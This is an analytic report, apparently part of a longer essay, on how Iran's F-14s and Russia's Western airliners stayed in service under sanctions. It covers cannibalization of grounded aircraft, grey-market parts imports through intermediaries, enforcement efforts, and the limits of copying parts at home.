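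Parts for the F-14 were the hardest to buy, but Iran had lost very few F-14s, so it had more donors for each one it flew than it had for any other type. That probably helped keep the F-14 in service through the mid-1980s. If the donors had few usable parts left in 1984, though, Iran must have been getting parts elsewhere or making them by the 1990s, when it was still flying about two dozen F-14s.

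### Russian airliners

Russian airlines did not have a decade's worth of parts. In 2022 they relied on components in stock and recently completed maintenance, according to Forecast International's *Maintenance Pressures Mount for Russian Commercial Operators*. A recent major overhaul serves as a stockpile because the aircraft can fly for years before it needs another. Pobeda, Aeroflot's low-cost airline, cut its active fleet by about 40 per cent to save resources.

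Closed airspace had also left airlines with more jets than they could use, so they lost little by stripping the first ones for parts. Cyprus Mail's *Russia starts stripping jetliners for parts as sanctions bite* (2022), a Reuters report from that August, gave the first detailed examples. Aeroflot was dismantling a Superjet and an almost new Airbus A350, and taking equipment from a couple of its Boeing 737s and Airbus A320s to supply the others. An engine had been moved from one Superjet to another, though airlines also swap engines in normal times. About 50 Aeroflot aircraft, 15 per cent of the fleet, had not taken off since late July.

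In June 2022 the Russian government had advised airlines to dismantle part of the foreign fleet for parts so that two-thirds of it could keep flying until the end of 2025. In its development plan, the government expected the A350 to be one of the hardest types to support because it was maintained abroad. Three of Aeroflot's seven A350s had not flown for about three months when Reuters checked, but by June 2026 only one was out of service, according to Kommersant. This is consistent with one aircraft supplying parts to the other six, although Aeroflot may also have found parts in other ways.

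Officials were less open about the practice in public. In March 2023 the transport minister, Vitaly Savelyev, told a parliamentary committee that "not a single aircraft has been cannibalized" out of 1,167. Russian Aviation's *Transport Minister denies claims that aircraft in Russia are stripped for parts* (2023) explains the term as complete dismantling. Savelyev may have been right in that narrow sense, since an airline can take a few parts from an aircraft and replace them later. But the denial is hard to believe if the word has its ordinary meaning, because on 26 December 2022 Rosaviatsia had formally approved fitting parts from grounded aircraft to working ones.

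The Russian government classified the clauses on cannibalization. Airline sources told the newspaper Izvestia that engineers must test a part taken from another aircraft before it receives its approval tag and again after installation, according to Aviation Week's *Russian Regulator Approves Aircraft Cannibalization Amid Sanctions*. Because the rules are secret, outsiders can only estimate how common cannibalization is. Novaya Gazeta Europe estimated in 2023 that it had probably involved 25 to 30 per cent of the fleet, but acknowledged that precise data did not exist. The figure would include aircraft that lost one or two parts and flew again.

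By 2025 Aeroflot seems to have been buying aircraft to strip for parts. That year the group took over eight Boeings that had belonged to Volga-Dnepr, a cargo company whose Western aircraft had mostly stood idle since the invasion of Ukraine. Kommersant reported that the deal covered six 737-800 freighters and two 747-400s and was worth about $130 million. The money came from the National Welfare Fund, a state reserve, according to Air Data News' *Aeroflot Group confirms addition of eight used aircraft, including freighters*.

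Aeroflot confirmed that eight aircraft had joined its fleet but did not say that it would dismantle them. The evidence that it will is circumstantial but strong. Aeroflot gave up its cargo airline after a bankruptcy in 2010, the cargo market was stagnant, and converting a freighter into a passenger jet costs too much. The eight aircraft are of two types, and Aeroflot's airlines fly passenger versions of both. Charter 97's *Russian Aeroflot Will Dismantle Eight Boeing Airplanes For Spare Parts At Once* (2025) quotes a Kommersant source as saying that importing the same components would be "many times more expensive". Volga-Dnepr had also settled with the aircraft's Irish owner, AerCap, so Aeroflot could strip them without damaging property that a foreign company still hoped to recover.

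In the depletion formula, such a purchase raises U without taking any aircraft out of passenger service. The 737s are probably more useful than the 747s, because only two of the eight 747s at Rossiya, an Aeroflot subsidiary, were flying in June 2026, so six were already available as donors. The supply has to last a long time because Aeroflot plans to keep its Boeing and Airbus narrowbodies, the single-aisle jets that do most of its flying, until 2030–35, according to ch-aviation's *Aeroflot to retain Boeing, Airbus narrowbodies until 2030-35*.

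### What donors cannot supply

Removing parts from a donor machine ruins some of them. Mechanics have to disconnect hydraulic lines and electrical plugs, break seals and take out single-use fasteners, often in a cramped bay full of other working equipment, and they can bend a pin or crack a housing during any transfer.

A part removed intact from one aircraft may not fit another. Manufacturers revise their designs, so two aircraft of the same model, built ten years apart, can have flight computers that do the same job with different plugs or software. The manufacturer's documents list which versions are interchangeable. Without an up-to-date list, an owner has to experiment, which is risky with a flight computer. If a fleet of 70 aircraft is split among three incompatible versions, the owner can swap parts only between aircraft of the same version, which leaves fewer possible donors for each.

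Airlines also need a used part's history. If a part has a fixed life, the airline must log every hour or flight against it. Without that log, a test can show that the part works but not how much of its life remains. Some Russian airlines knowingly exceeded these limits, making 2,000 flights in 2022 on aircraft with expired parts, according to Salisbury. Lost records also reduce an aircraft's value. Even if an airline puts back everything it took from a jet, it may still be unable to sell the jet abroad, because foreign buyers need to trace each part.

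The airframe is even harder to replace, because it wears out with flying and can't be taken from a donor aircraft. Russia's air force has flown heavily during the war instead of rationing its hours. Salisbury quotes a RAND analyst's estimate from March 2024 that this was using up airframe life equivalent to 26 new aircraft a year, when the air force was buying only about 20 of its main fighter types.

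Cannibalization helps least when every donor has the same fault. This happened with the Airbus A320neo family, which airlines can order with either Pratt & Whitney engines or CFM's LEAP. The Moscow Times' *Half of Russia’s Airbus A320neo Fleet Grounded Amid Engine Problems, Sanctions* (2024) reports that Pratt & Whitney's parent, RTX, disclosed a "rare condition" in the metal of certain engine parts in 2023. Airlines would have to remove and inspect the engines earlier than planned. Russian airlines had no approved workshop to send them to, and a Pratt & Whitney engine from a parked A320neo was little help because it could have the same fault and also needed early inspection.

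Russia had 66 Airbus A320neo-family aircraft in November 2024, and 34 of them were out of use. S7, which flies the Pratt & Whitney version, had parked 31 of its 39. The other airlines had parked only three of their 27, most of which have LEAP engines.

Two of Kommersant's sources said S7 was saving the engines for the next busy season, when most of the aircraft would return. Two others said the engines on more than 20 of the jets had already reached the end of their working lives, according to Meduza's *Unable to service engines due to sanctions* (2024). The second account looks closer to the truth, since S7 still had 32 of the aircraft on the ground in late June 2026, at the height of the season. If its fleet is otherwise unchanged, S7 has more than four idle A320neos for each one it flies. It should have plenty of brakes, pumps and flight computers but too few engines.

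Repairing the engines would solve the problem, but neither S7's own maintenance company nor workshops in Iran had managed it, a source at the Transport Ministry told Kommersant. ch-aviation's *Russia's S7 Airlines to decommission neo fleet* describes Iran's workshops as used to "more mass-produced and understandable equipment". S7 did begin repairing another engine in 2025, the General Electric CF34, an older design for smaller jets, according to Aviation Week's *Russia’s S7 Says It Mastered Repairs Of Another Western Turbofan*. It has also brought two of its parked A320neos back from long storage, according to ch-aviation's *Russia's S7 recovers two A320neo jets from lengthy storage*.

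The trouble has since spread to other airlines. In June 2026 Kommersant found that all eight of Ural Airlines' A321neos were grounded, along with both of Smartavia's A320neos and three of Aeroflot's six, a total of 13 outside S7, up from three in late 2024. Most of the jets outside S7 had LEAP engines, so the flaw in Pratt & Whitney's metal is probably not the only cause. Workshops around the world are short of capacity for both engines, according to *IATA Report Flags Engine Troubles Hitting Narrowbody Airlines* (Tore, 2026). Russian buyers are therefore competing with airlines everywhere for spare engines.

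The Superjet has a similar weakness in its SaM-146 engine, a joint Russian and French product. In June 2026, three airlines, Rossiya, Red Wings and Azimuth, had 24 of their 117 Superjets out of service, and at least three of those had stopped flying that month because of engine faults. Russian airlines can, at least in principle, look abroad for an old 737 to strip for parts, but almost every Superjet is already in Russia. They have no larger fleet to draw on when the engines wear out. Aeroflot's chief executive, Sergei Alexandrovsky, wants the state to pay to replace the SaM-146 with a new Russian engine. Without a subsidy, he said, the Superjet fleet will gradually shrink at every airline that flies it (Meduza, *Aeroflot fears Superjet fleet will shrink without state help replacing engines*, 2026).

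## Buying parts through intermediaries

Stocks and donor machines hold a fixed number of parts, so an embargoed owner that wants to keep its machines running for decades has to find more. It can often buy them from an intermediary that the manufacturer could legally supply. Many of the parts on this grey market are second-hand.

### What a grey market needs

The most important condition is a large installed base, meaning many machines of the same type in use worldwide. Dealers buy retired jets and strip them for parts that brokers can sell. As an invented example, suppose 10,000 aircraft of one type exist and 3 per cent retire each year, putting the parts of 300 aircraft on the market. An embargoed fleet that needs ten aircraft's worth of parts a year would take about 3 per cent of the supply, which few people would notice. If only 100 such aircraft existed outside the embargoed country,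 three would retire each year, and the same fleet would need more than three times the parts on sale.

A part is also easier to trade if it is small and valuable. In November 2022 a Ural Airlines Airbus A320 in Yekaterinburg was waiting for a navigation unit with a declared value of more than $250,000. The American company Northrop Grumman had made the unit in 2008, and it had since flown on several aircraft, including one in Saudi Arabia, according to a Reuters investigation carried by the Cyprus Mail. Ural Airlines had imported more than 20 of these units since the invasion of Ukraine. Two came through the United Arab Emirates from civil engineering firms in Tajikistan.

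Northrop Grumman told Reuters that it had found no sales or repairs for Russian customers. That is plausible because a manufacturer knows who first bought a part but often loses track of it afterwards. *Why Russian Airplanes Keep Flying despite the Imposed Sanctions* (Romanovskiy and Tsybulina, 2023), an investigation for the Russian outlet IStories, describes a Lithuanian dealer who sold parts to a company in Kyrgyzstan on condition that they did not go to Russia. According to customs records, a Russian airline received them, and the dealer said the Kyrgyz company had deceived him.

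Brokers also need a country to work from, such as the UAE, Turkey, China or India. These countries have not joined the sanctions, so a company there can usually sell Boeing parts to Aeroflot without breaking local law. The sale may still break Western law, which also covers indirect shipments, as a London lawyer explains in Komersant Ukrainian's *Where did Russia source critical components for civil aviation in 2025?*.

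### Iran's F-14s and Boeings

The CIA reported in September 1984 that tyres and seats were the easiest parts for Iran to buy, because governments controlled them loosely. Iran ordered many parts by contacting companies listed in *Interavia*, a Swiss defence publication. It also obtained some avionics, usually at inflated prices and by roundabout routes. Parts that only American weapons manufacturers could supply were the hardest to get, and those for the F-14 were "almost impossible to obtain".

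Iran re-registered its military Boeing 707s and 747s as civilian aircraft and bought parts for them as an airline would. Airlines all over the world flew these types, which helps explain why Iran kept them in better condition than its fighters.

Grumman had built more than 600 F-14s for the US Navy, but the Navy was the only owner besides Iran. Several countries flew the F-4, so Iran had more possible sellers of F-4 parts, including some whose governments might tolerate the sales. The number of owners does not explain the F-5's record well. More than twenty countries flew it, yet only a quarter of Iran's surviving F-5s were operational in 1984. A good supply of parts abroad evidently did not guarantee that Iran could obtain, pay for and fit them during a war.

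Iran turned to smugglers for F-14 parts. In 1985 American agents broke up a ring that had stolen parts from the US Navy to sell to Iran. In 1998 they arrested a man on charges of trying to send Iran parts for the aircraft's engines. The secret American arms sales of 1985–86, known as the Iran-Contra affair, do not seem to have helped the F-14s. The official accounts list anti-tank missiles, Hawk anti-aircraft missiles and Hawk spare parts, but no aircraft parts.

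A better opportunity came when the US Navy began to retire the F-14 and the Pentagon sold unwanted equipment through a contractor's public website. Pentagon rules required the most sensitive items to be destroyed. In 2006 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, tested whether this was happening. An investigator using a false identity paid about $58 for 591 electronic items that had originally cost $112,700. They included 12 classified microcircuits used in the F-14, according to GAO's *DOD Excess Property* (2006). The investigator also bought an item listed as an F-14 signal coupler but received something else, so the Pentagon had apparently lost track of the coupler. In about eight months, at least 79 buyers acquired 2,669 sensitive items of all kinds.

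The test showed that a stranger could buy F-14 parts, but not how many went to Iran. Criminal cases provide more direct evidence. The Pentagon had sold forbidden equipment, including F-14 parts, at least half a dozen times to middlemen for countries including Iran and China, according to China Daily's *Iran gets army gear in Pentagon sale* (2007), an Associated Press story. Stephen Bogni, who headed arms export investigations at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement, expected Iran to seek parts more aggressively. He said Iran could make only about 15 per cent of them itself, according to The New York Sun's *Iran Obtains Sensitive American Military Equipment in Pentagon Sale*.

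The Pentagon then suspended sales of every part that could fit an F-14. Crooks and Liars' *GAO* (2007), a blog post quoting a news report, says that another sale followed this announcement. In February 2007 the contractor sold about 1,400 such parts because the Pentagon had failed to update its automated list of banned items. The Pentagon tried to get them back, but some customers denied receiving theirs, according to GAO's *Sales of Sensitive Military Property to the Public* (2007). Controls had otherwise improved a great deal. GAO checked more than ten million items offered for sale over seven months and found that the contractor had sold 295 it was required to destroy or disable, all in the first month.

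Later in 2007 the Pentagon began shredding its retired F-14s, and Congress soon banned the sale of F-14 parts to anyone except museums. The United States could cut off the supply this way because it owned every F-14 outside Iran, whereas no government controls all the world's spare Boeing 737s. Losing the last foreign supply did not ground Iran's fleet quickly, since about ten of its F-14s still worked almost two decades later.

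### How much Russia imported

Russian buyers have reportedly also used intermediaries to get some parts for ASML's older chipmaking tools, but the trade in aircraft parts is far better documented. Several groups of journalists obtained Russian customs records, which list the goods, their declared value, the sender and the recipient.

Reuters found that at least $1.2 billion worth of aircraft parts had reached Russian airlines in 14 months. The Finnish broadcaster Yle, which got its records from a commercial data seller, studied a longer period and found about 4,000 shipments from more than 360 companies. They included €600 million worth of Airbus parts and €400 million worth of Boeing parts, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Has Imported 1Bln Euros in Sanctioned Aircraft Parts Since 2022*. The IStories investigation had a much lower total:

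| Study | Period | What it counted | Total | Average per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IStories | March 2022 – March 2023 | Original Boeing and Airbus parts | 18 billion roubles (roughly $260 million at the time) | $20 million |
| Reuters | May 2022 – June 2023 | Aircraft parts sent directly to airlines or their maintenance units | $1.2 billion | $86 million |
| Yle | February 2022 – September 2024 | Airbus and Boeing parts | €1 billion (about $1.1 billion) | $34 million |

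The studies probably differ mainly in what they counted as an aircraft part. Yle looked only for Airbus and Boeing equipment, whereas Reuters seems to have included more kinds of parts. An A320 contains thousands of parts from other companies, such as Northrop Grumman's navigation unit, and some of these could be in Reuters' total but not in Yle's. The gap would be larger if Reuters had included parts that went to Russian trading companies. One such company, Protektor, bought about 2 billion roubles' worth of Boeing parts, according to the IStories data. Its revenue grew almost 200-fold in 2022.

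The shipments that Yle identified were probably worth slightly less than €1 billion. The Moscow Times reports the total as "at least" €1 billion, and Air Data News' *Russia reportedly received €1 billion in spare parts for Boeing and Airbus* has "up to", but Euromaidan Press' *YLE* (2025) gives "almost" €600 million for Airbus and "nearly" €400 million for Boeing. Yle thought that actual imports might be higher. All three studies depend on values that importers declared, which include the middlemen's profit and may be false. The totals can't be added together, because the periods overlap and many of the same shipments must appear in more than one.

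Russia has since stopped publishing detailed trade statistics, so newer estimates rely on other countries' records. Bloomberg identified at least 30 companies that exported aircraft parts to Russia in 2025, according to Komersant Ukrainian, but not every country releases data on individual transactions. China exported at least $961 million worth of aircraft parts to Russia between March 2022 and February 2026, four times as much as in the four years before the invasion, according to UNITED24 Media's *India Tied to Supply Chains Sending Sanctioned Aircraft Parts to Russia*. That total may include parts made in China.

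In late 2026 the Dossier Center, a Russian investigative group, put the whole illegal trade in spare parts at about $1 billion a year, according to BlackSeaNews' *ФСБ контролює підпільні постачання для Boeing і Airbus до РФ*. Reuters' figure implies almost exactly the same annual rate. A billion dollars is about $9 for each of the 109 million passengers Russian airlines carried in 2025.

### Prices, delays and fake parts

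The best evidence on how individual parts travel comes from shipments through India. In *Boeing and Airbus shipments passed on to Russia via India, despite sanctions*, Varon, Matthews and colleagues (2025) matched serial numbers and cargo codes in export records with those in import records. They traced more than 700 cargoes, worth more than $50 million in total, from Western companies through India to Russia between January 2023 and September 2024. Over 40 per cent appeared to have started in the United States. One of the Indian intermediaries had begun as a clothing retailer and moved into aircraft parts in 2023. The Western suppliers did not necessarily know where their parts were going.

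Russian airlines pay extra for this service, but estimates of how much vary widely:

| Purchase | Price or value before resale | Extra cost to the Russian buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Cockpit display sent through India in 2023 | $500,000 | $60,000 in planned commissions (12%) |
| Jet engines for Rossiya | About $17 million | About $7 million (41%) |
| Older A320 engine for S7, December 2025 | $3.6 million | $2.15 million (60%) |
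| Parts from the Protektor group | World market price | 100–400% |

The display's commissions are the most reliable figure here because they come from emails that American investigators obtained, though they may not include every markup. Value the Markets' *Aircraft Engine Deal Raises Questions Over Sanctions Compliance and Profitability* reports the markup on Rossiya's engines, which the Indian seller earned in two months. The S7 engine example comes from a weaker source, JBizNews' *Russia’s Airlines Keep Flying as Shadow Parts Network Beats Sanctions*. The Dossier Center made the Protektor estimate. Cheap parts can carry larger percentage markups than engines because a broker takes similar risks to move either. An airline may also pay a very high price for a small part if an aircraft is grounded without it.

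Waiting times seem to have shortened after the first months. Oleg Panteleev, who runs a Moscow aviation think tank, told Reuters that airlines found new suppliers within two or three months and, after six to nine months, had enough alternatives to bring down prices and delivery times. Ural Airlines' A320 flew again ten days after it had landed in Yekaterinburg, but one successful delivery is not enough to estimate the average wait. Russia's industry minister said that about $500 million worth of parts that Russia had bought never arrived because the United States froze them.

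A buyer who cannot ask the manufacturer to confirm a part's history is also more exposed to fakes. Airbus told Yle that it could track genuine parts but had "no means to control the use of non-genuine parts". Fakes are a problem even for airlines with full vendor support. Clyde & Co's *Aircraft Parts Fraud* (2024) discusses attempts to evade sanctions and the case of AOG Technics, a parts supplier under criminal investigation in Britain. Airlines outside Russia had found AOG Technics parts in their engines and removed them with the manufacturers' help, which a Russian airline could not expect. Public evidence on how many fake parts Russia has received is very thin, and an airline that discovered one would have little reason to announce it.

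### Enforcement

Western governments have punished some of the people and companies involved. Two Russians living in Florida admitted to illegal deals worth more than $4.5 million (US Department of Justice, *Russian Nationals Admit to Illegally Sending Controlled Aviation Technology to Russia*) and were sentenced to 70 months and two years in prison (FedAgent, *Sending Aircraft Parts to Russia Lands Two Men to Federal Prison*). In August 2026, another Russian in Florida was convicted of exporting more than $900,000 worth of components, some of them to Aeroflot (IANS, *Russian convicted of smuggling US jet parts*, 2026). A Belarusian woman extradited with France's help also pleaded guilty (US Department of Justice, *Belarusian Woman Pleads Guilty to Illegally Exporting U.S.-Sourced Aviation Components to Russia*, 2026).

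The two Florida cases involved about $5.4 million in total, roughly 0.5% of a year's trade as estimated by the Dossier Center. Prosecutions have not stopped the trade, but they may deter many more sellers than they catch, and the high markups suggest that brokers charge for the risk.

Sanctions on intermediaries have had mixed results. In October 2024 the United States sanctioned 19 Indian firms, including three of the 12 aircraft parts suppliers that Varon and colleagues had identified. India's exports to Russia of goods on the Western list of high-priority items fell by more than half in 2025, to $248.6 million, according to StateWatch (2026). The list also covers servers, electronics and bearings, so the drop is weak evidence about aircraft parts. S7's engine came through India more than a year after those sanctions. The company that shipped it reportedly shared an address, a logo and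 directors with a firm already under US sanctions.

Yle found the same problem in Dubai, where several companies quickly replace each one that is sanctioned. Nordwind, a Russian airline, had been importing hundreds of parts from a Turkish company that belonged to the husband of the airline's owner. These shipments stopped three days after Reuters asked about them, but another company in the same Turkish town continued to supply the airline. The European Union has responded by aiming more measures at intermediaries. Its 20th sanctions package, in April 2026, included companies that help Russia evade the rules, according to the *Sanctions monitoring report* (2026) from Ukraine's Ministry of Energy.

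Supplies are easier to block when there are few sellers. The Russian-built Superjet gets some components from Superjet International, a company near Venice. In March 2024 the company sent a $400,000 cockpit control to an Indian firm, which quickly passed it on to Moscow. When journalists presented their findings, Superjet International said it would temporarily suspend business with the Indian firm. A Russian airline looking for a 737 part would have tried another dealer, but few companies stock Superjet parts.

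Russia's own security services have also threatened the supply, because importers who depend on secrecy are easy to extort. The Dossier Center estimates that Protektor's group met up to half of the largest airlines' needs for scarce components. People connected to the Federal Security Service allegedly took half of the group's assets in return for protection, then demanded $100 million from its founder. After he refused and fled the country, they reportedly took over the import channel, so the parts may keep coming.

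### Whole engines and overhauls

Richard Aboulafia attributed Russian airlines' survival in 2022 partly to leaky sanctions. Customs records support this for ordinary parts such as brakes, valves, cockpit displays and landing gear. The timing suggests that brokers mattered more after the first few months, when airlines could no longer rely mainly on their stocks. A more sceptical view is that brokers can supply small parts but not engines or engine overhauls, without which an airliner cannot keep flying for long.

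Russia has bought whole engines as well as spare parts. The deals for Rossiya and S7 were priced well above an ordinary spare part, and Yle's data included brand-new engines. Oleksandr Laneckij, the consultant in Lithuania, estimates that as many as 50 complete engines reach Russian airlines each year, according to JBizNews. Some entire aircraft have also arrived. A former Etihad jet built in 2011 flew from storage in Istanbul to Oman in April 2026 and reached Moscow a month later with a Russian registration, according to the investigative outlet The Insider.

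Fifty engines a year would help substantially but probably not be enough. Russian airlines were operating about 460 Airbus and Boeing passenger jets in April 2026, with over 900 engines between them. Assuming each engine needs a major overhaul every six years, about 150 would be due each year. The purchases would cover a third of those at most, since second-hand engines may arrive with much of their life already used. The airlines would have to overhaul the other 100 or so themselves, take replacements from parked aircraft or have the work done abroad.

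Brokers can arrange some foreign repairs. Parts sometimes leave Russia under foreign ownership and return through companies that exist for a single transaction, according to JBizNews. A Latvian broker has admitted in an American court to conspiring to arrange the "sale, repair and shipment" of avionics for customers in Russia and elsewhere, FlightGlobal reports. An engine is harder to disguise than a cockpit instrument because it occupies a workshop for weeks or months, and the workshop needs the engine's records and usually the manufacturer's parts.

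The A320neo is the clearest sign that brokers cannot supply everything. The number operating in Russia has fallen by about three-quarters, according to UNITED24 Media, while the number of older Airbuses and Boeings has been fairly stable since 2023. The same airlines fly both generations under the same sanctions and can use the same intermediaries, which suggests that weak enforcement alone is not enough to keep aircraft flying.

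Airlines have retired many older A320s and 737s, which releases their engines for sale. They want to keep their A320neos, so few of those engines come up for sale even though the A320neo is one of the world's most common new airliners. The worldwide shortage of engine workshops adds to the competition for engines. At the peak in 2025, 648 aircraft with the same family of Pratt & Whitney engines were on the ground waiting for a workshop, according to Emerton's *Single aisle aircraft engines MRO* (2026). Russian buyers would have to outbid airlines that could offer the seller a legal deal, and would still need somewhere to overhaul the engine later.

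## Copying parts at home

Brokers can find brakes and cockpit displays for Russian airlines, but they can't find enough engines. Iran eventually lost its last foreign source of F-14 parts. When a part can't be bought abroad, the remaining option is to make it at home. Without the manufacturer's drawings, this requires reverse engineering, which means working out how to make a part by measuring and testing an example.

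Companies in the United States legally copy aircraft parts, get the aviation regulator to approve each one and sell them to airlines for less than the original maker charges. But these companies can buy any alloy or machine tool they need, and as many original parts as they want to cut up, which an embargoed owner often can't do.

### How engineers copy a part

Engineers begin by measuring an existing part. A machine touches a probe to hundreds of points on the part's surface and records their positions, often to within a few thousandths of a millimetre. An X-ray scanner can measure the holes and passages inside. The result is an accurate model of that one part, including any wear.

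They then identify the material. A spectrometer measures the proportion of each metal in an alloy. A hardness test and a microscope offer clues to how the maker heated and worked it, because heating and forging change the metal's crystal grains. Looking at the grains usually means cutting up the part, which is a serious loss for an owner with few good ones left.

Tolerances are harder to recover. A drawing gives a permitted range for each dimension, such as a diameter between 19.98 and 20.02 mm. If engineers have one example that measures 19.99 mm, they know only that the range includes 19.99. More examples help, but slowly. If the maker's parts fall evenly across the permitted range, n examples will on average span

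(n − 1) / (n + 1)

of it. That is a third of the range with two examples, two-thirds with five and 82 per cent with ten. Engineers who guess too wide a range will make some copies that jam or leak. If they guess too narrow a range, they will scrap good parts and pay for precision they don't need.

Engineers next have to work out how the part was made, including the temperatures, the timings and the order of the steps. A finished part holds only hints of these, so they try a process, cut up the result, compare it with the original and try again.

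Finally, engineers have to show that the copy will last. To be 95 per cent confident that no more than a fraction p of the copies will fail, they need about 3/p tests without a failure. Ruling out a failure rate of 10 per cent takes about 30 tests, 1 per cent about 300, and 0.1 per cent about 3,000. Engineers can run fewer tests by loading parts beyond their normal levels and by using data from similar parts, though the original manufacturer has most of that data. A regulator then decides whether the evidence is good enough.

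A part can fit an aircraft and still not be good enough to keep it in service. Salisbury cites a 2024 Russian legal case in which five Il-76 transport aircraft went out of service because someone had replaced their wheel bearings with poor-quality ones that evidently fitted.

### A bracket, a turbine blade and a radar module

An aluminium bracket that holds a pipe in place is easy to copy. Its maker probably cut it from a standard alloy and gave it a heat treatment described in engineering handbooks. A good workshop could copy it within days, making it slightly thicker if unsure of the strength. A tyre is harder to copy because cutting it open shows the layers of cord, but not the full recipe for the rubber or how long the maker cured it.

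A scanner can record the shape of a modern jet engine's turbine blade in an afternoon, but a working copy must also survive gas hotter than the melting point of its own metal. It therefore needs cooling air from internal passages and usually a protective coating. In many modern engines, each of the hottest blades is a single crystal, because hot metal tends to stretch and crack at the boundaries between crystals. To make one, the manufacturer pours molten alloy into a mould and draws the mould slowly out of a furnace so that the metal solidifies from one end to the other. If the temperature or speed is slightly wrong, extra crystals form and the blade has to be scrapped.

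Engineers with a finished turbine blade can tell that it is a single crystal and what its alloy contains. They can't tell from the blade how hot the furnace was or how fast the mold was drawn out of it, so they must find both by trial and error. A bad copy may look perfect and run for a hundred hours before it breaks.

Engineers can photograph a radar module's circuit boards and trace the connections, but its behaviour depends on its chips, some of them custom-made, and on software that the maker may have locked against copying. Older radars have fewer chips, but their high-power transmitter tubes are hard to make. A copied module also has to match the rest of the radar in frequency and timing. It may be easier to design a new module that does the same job and fits the same socket.

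### Iran's home-made parts

In September 1984 the CIA reported that Iran Aircraft Industries had been trying "without much success" to make engine parts for the F-4, even with help from Swiss and Filipino technicians. The F-4's engine, the General Electric J79, is a 1950s design that predates single-crystal blades, so its parts were far from the hardest to make. But Iran was only five years past its revolution and at war, so the failure is weak evidence of what it could do later.

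Iranian officials have since claimed much more. The claim with the best outside support is that Iran can overhaul its American aircraft. American intelligence observed F-4s at the company's workshops in the early 1980s, and some F-14s were still flying almost half a century after delivery, which would have been impossible without deep overhauls. Russian airlines have also sent Iran maintenance work since 2022, though Salisbury notes that the Iranian workshops were reportedly slow.

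Evidence for home-made F-14 parts is mostly indirect. Iran kept F-14s flying long after it had nearly run out of donor aircraft, but smugglers supplied some of the parts, so the number of flying aircraft does not show how many parts Iran made itself. In 2007 the American customs official Stephen Bogni estimated the home-made share at 15 per cent, which suggests that home production was real but minor.

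Iran has also displayed copies of whole machines. In 2016 it unveiled a jet engine, the Owj, that closely resembles the General Electric J85 in the F-5. In 2018 it presented the Kowsar as a new fighter, but outside analysts quickly recognised it as an F-5. Photographs and film confirm that the Kowsar exists and flies, but they can't show how much of each aircraft came from an old F-5 or how long the engine lasts.

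### Putting a HAWK missile on the F-14

An owner can sometimes replace a part's function without copying the part. Iran's Phoenix missiles were failing by 1984. The CIA reported that technicians could not repair the missiles' faulty firing and guidance systems, and that Iran was short of the coolant the missiles needed. Copying the Phoenix would have meant reproducing its batteries, its electronics and its seeker, the small radar in its nose.

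Iran had another American missile, the HAWK, which its army and air force fired at aircraft from the ground. The secret American arms sales of 1985–86 gave Iran spare parts for the HAWK. Iran also received 18 more missiles, but it test-fired one and returned the other 17. Iranian engineers adapted the HAWK for the F-14 in a programme known as Sky Hawk.

The HAWK homes in on radar energy reflected off the target. A separate radar on the ground normally illuminates the target, but the F-14's own radar could do this, as it already did for the shorter-range Sparrow missile. The engineers had to attach the HAWK to the aircraft, connect it electrically and adapt the radar's signal to the missile's seeker. This was difficult but did not require a new seeker or a copy of any Phoenix part.

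The HAWK was worse than the Phoenix it replaced. It is about a metre longer and roughly 40 per cent heavier. The crew also had to keep the radar on one target until the missile hit, whereas an F-14 with Phoenixes could attack six targets at once. Photographs show F-14s carrying HAWKs, but there is little evidence that they worked in combat. In 2018 Iran announced production of another missile for the F-14, the Fakour-90, which looks like a Phoenix and seems to use HAWK technology. No independent test results are public.

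### Russian parts for Western jets

Russia had to change who could approve parts before airlines could legally fit Russian-made ones. Rosaviatsia certified five Russian companies to design minor changes to foreign aircraft and approve their repair documents, according to McMinn's *Russia to Produce Replacement Boeing and Airbus Parts*. Other countries do not have to accept these approvals. Even a substitute cabin part can make an aircraft's certificate invalid outside Russia, according to AVweb's *Russia To Start Making Bootleg Boeing, Airbus Parts*. This matters little to an airline that flies the aircraft only within Russia and never plans to sell it abroad.

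The best-known manufacturing project is a joint venture between Aeroflot and Rosatom, the state nuclear company. In October 2023 they planned to make air and water filters, cabin electronics, and plastic, metal, rubber and composite parts. Production was to begin in the first half of 2024, according to Aviacionline's *Rosatom to Produce Replica Airbus and Boeing Parts Amid Western Sanctions* (2023). By July 2024, according to Afterburner's *Russia to manufacture its own spare parts for Boeing and Airbus aircraft*, the list had grown to include air conditioning, power supplies, oxygen systems and firefighting equipment, and the start date had slipped to August.

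Some of these are safety equipment, so the plan went beyond seat covers and trays. But nothing on either list goes inside an engine, and neither company seems to have published how many parts the venture has made. Russian airlines were still importing roughly $1 billion of parts a year in 2026, which suggests that home production has replaced little of that trade.

The evidence of progress is firmer for engine repair. In October 2025 Rosaviatsia certified Aeroflot to repair the high-pressure compressor and turbine of the CFM56, the engine on its older Airbuses and Boeings, according to www1.ru's *«Аэрофлот» сам займётся ремонтом Boeing и Airbus в ожидании сотен МС-21-310* (2025). Aeroflot finished its first engine that December and planned to complete two more that month. Full-scale repair is due to start in the last quarter of 2027, according to www1.ru's *Own production for aircraft engine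 repair by 2027* (2025). If Russia's Western jets need about 150 engine overhauls a year, three engines would meet about 2% of that need. Repairing an engine also doesn't mean Aeroflot can make new turbine blades for it.

### Replacing whole airliners

The Russian government's larger plan was to replace the foreign aircraft altogether. In September 2022 the state conglomerate Rostec aimed to build 1,000 aircraft by 2030 (Gordon, 2022). Most of the airliners were to be Superjets, which seat about 100 people, and MC-21s, which seat up to 211 and compete with the Airbus A320. Both relied heavily on Western components, so Russia first had to redesign them.

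UNITED24 Media's *Russia Delays Domestic Aircraft Program to 2035 as Production Targets Slashed* lists what airlines should have had by the start of 2026 and what they received:

| Aircraft | Planned by the start of 2026 | Added to the fleet, 2022–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Superjet | 42 | 12 |
| Tu-214 | 20 | 1 |
| MC-21 | 18 | 0 |
| Il-114-300 | 10 | 0 |
| Il-96-300 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 93 | 13 |

Even 13 overstates what import substitution achieved, because the recent Superjets contained imported components from stock and the new Tu-214 also had foreign parts, according to The Insider's *Reverse thrust*. That Tu-214 reportedly carries a deputy prime minister (Stolyarov and Marrow, *Russia’s struggle to build commercial jets reflects deeper industrial malaise*, 2025). The BBC's Russian service counted only seven Superjets built between 2022 and 2024, against a plan for 108 airliners of all types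 (The Moscow Times, *Russia Builds 7 Passenger Planes Since Ukraine Invasion*, 2024). The counts probably differ because some aircraft joined airlines well after they left the factory.

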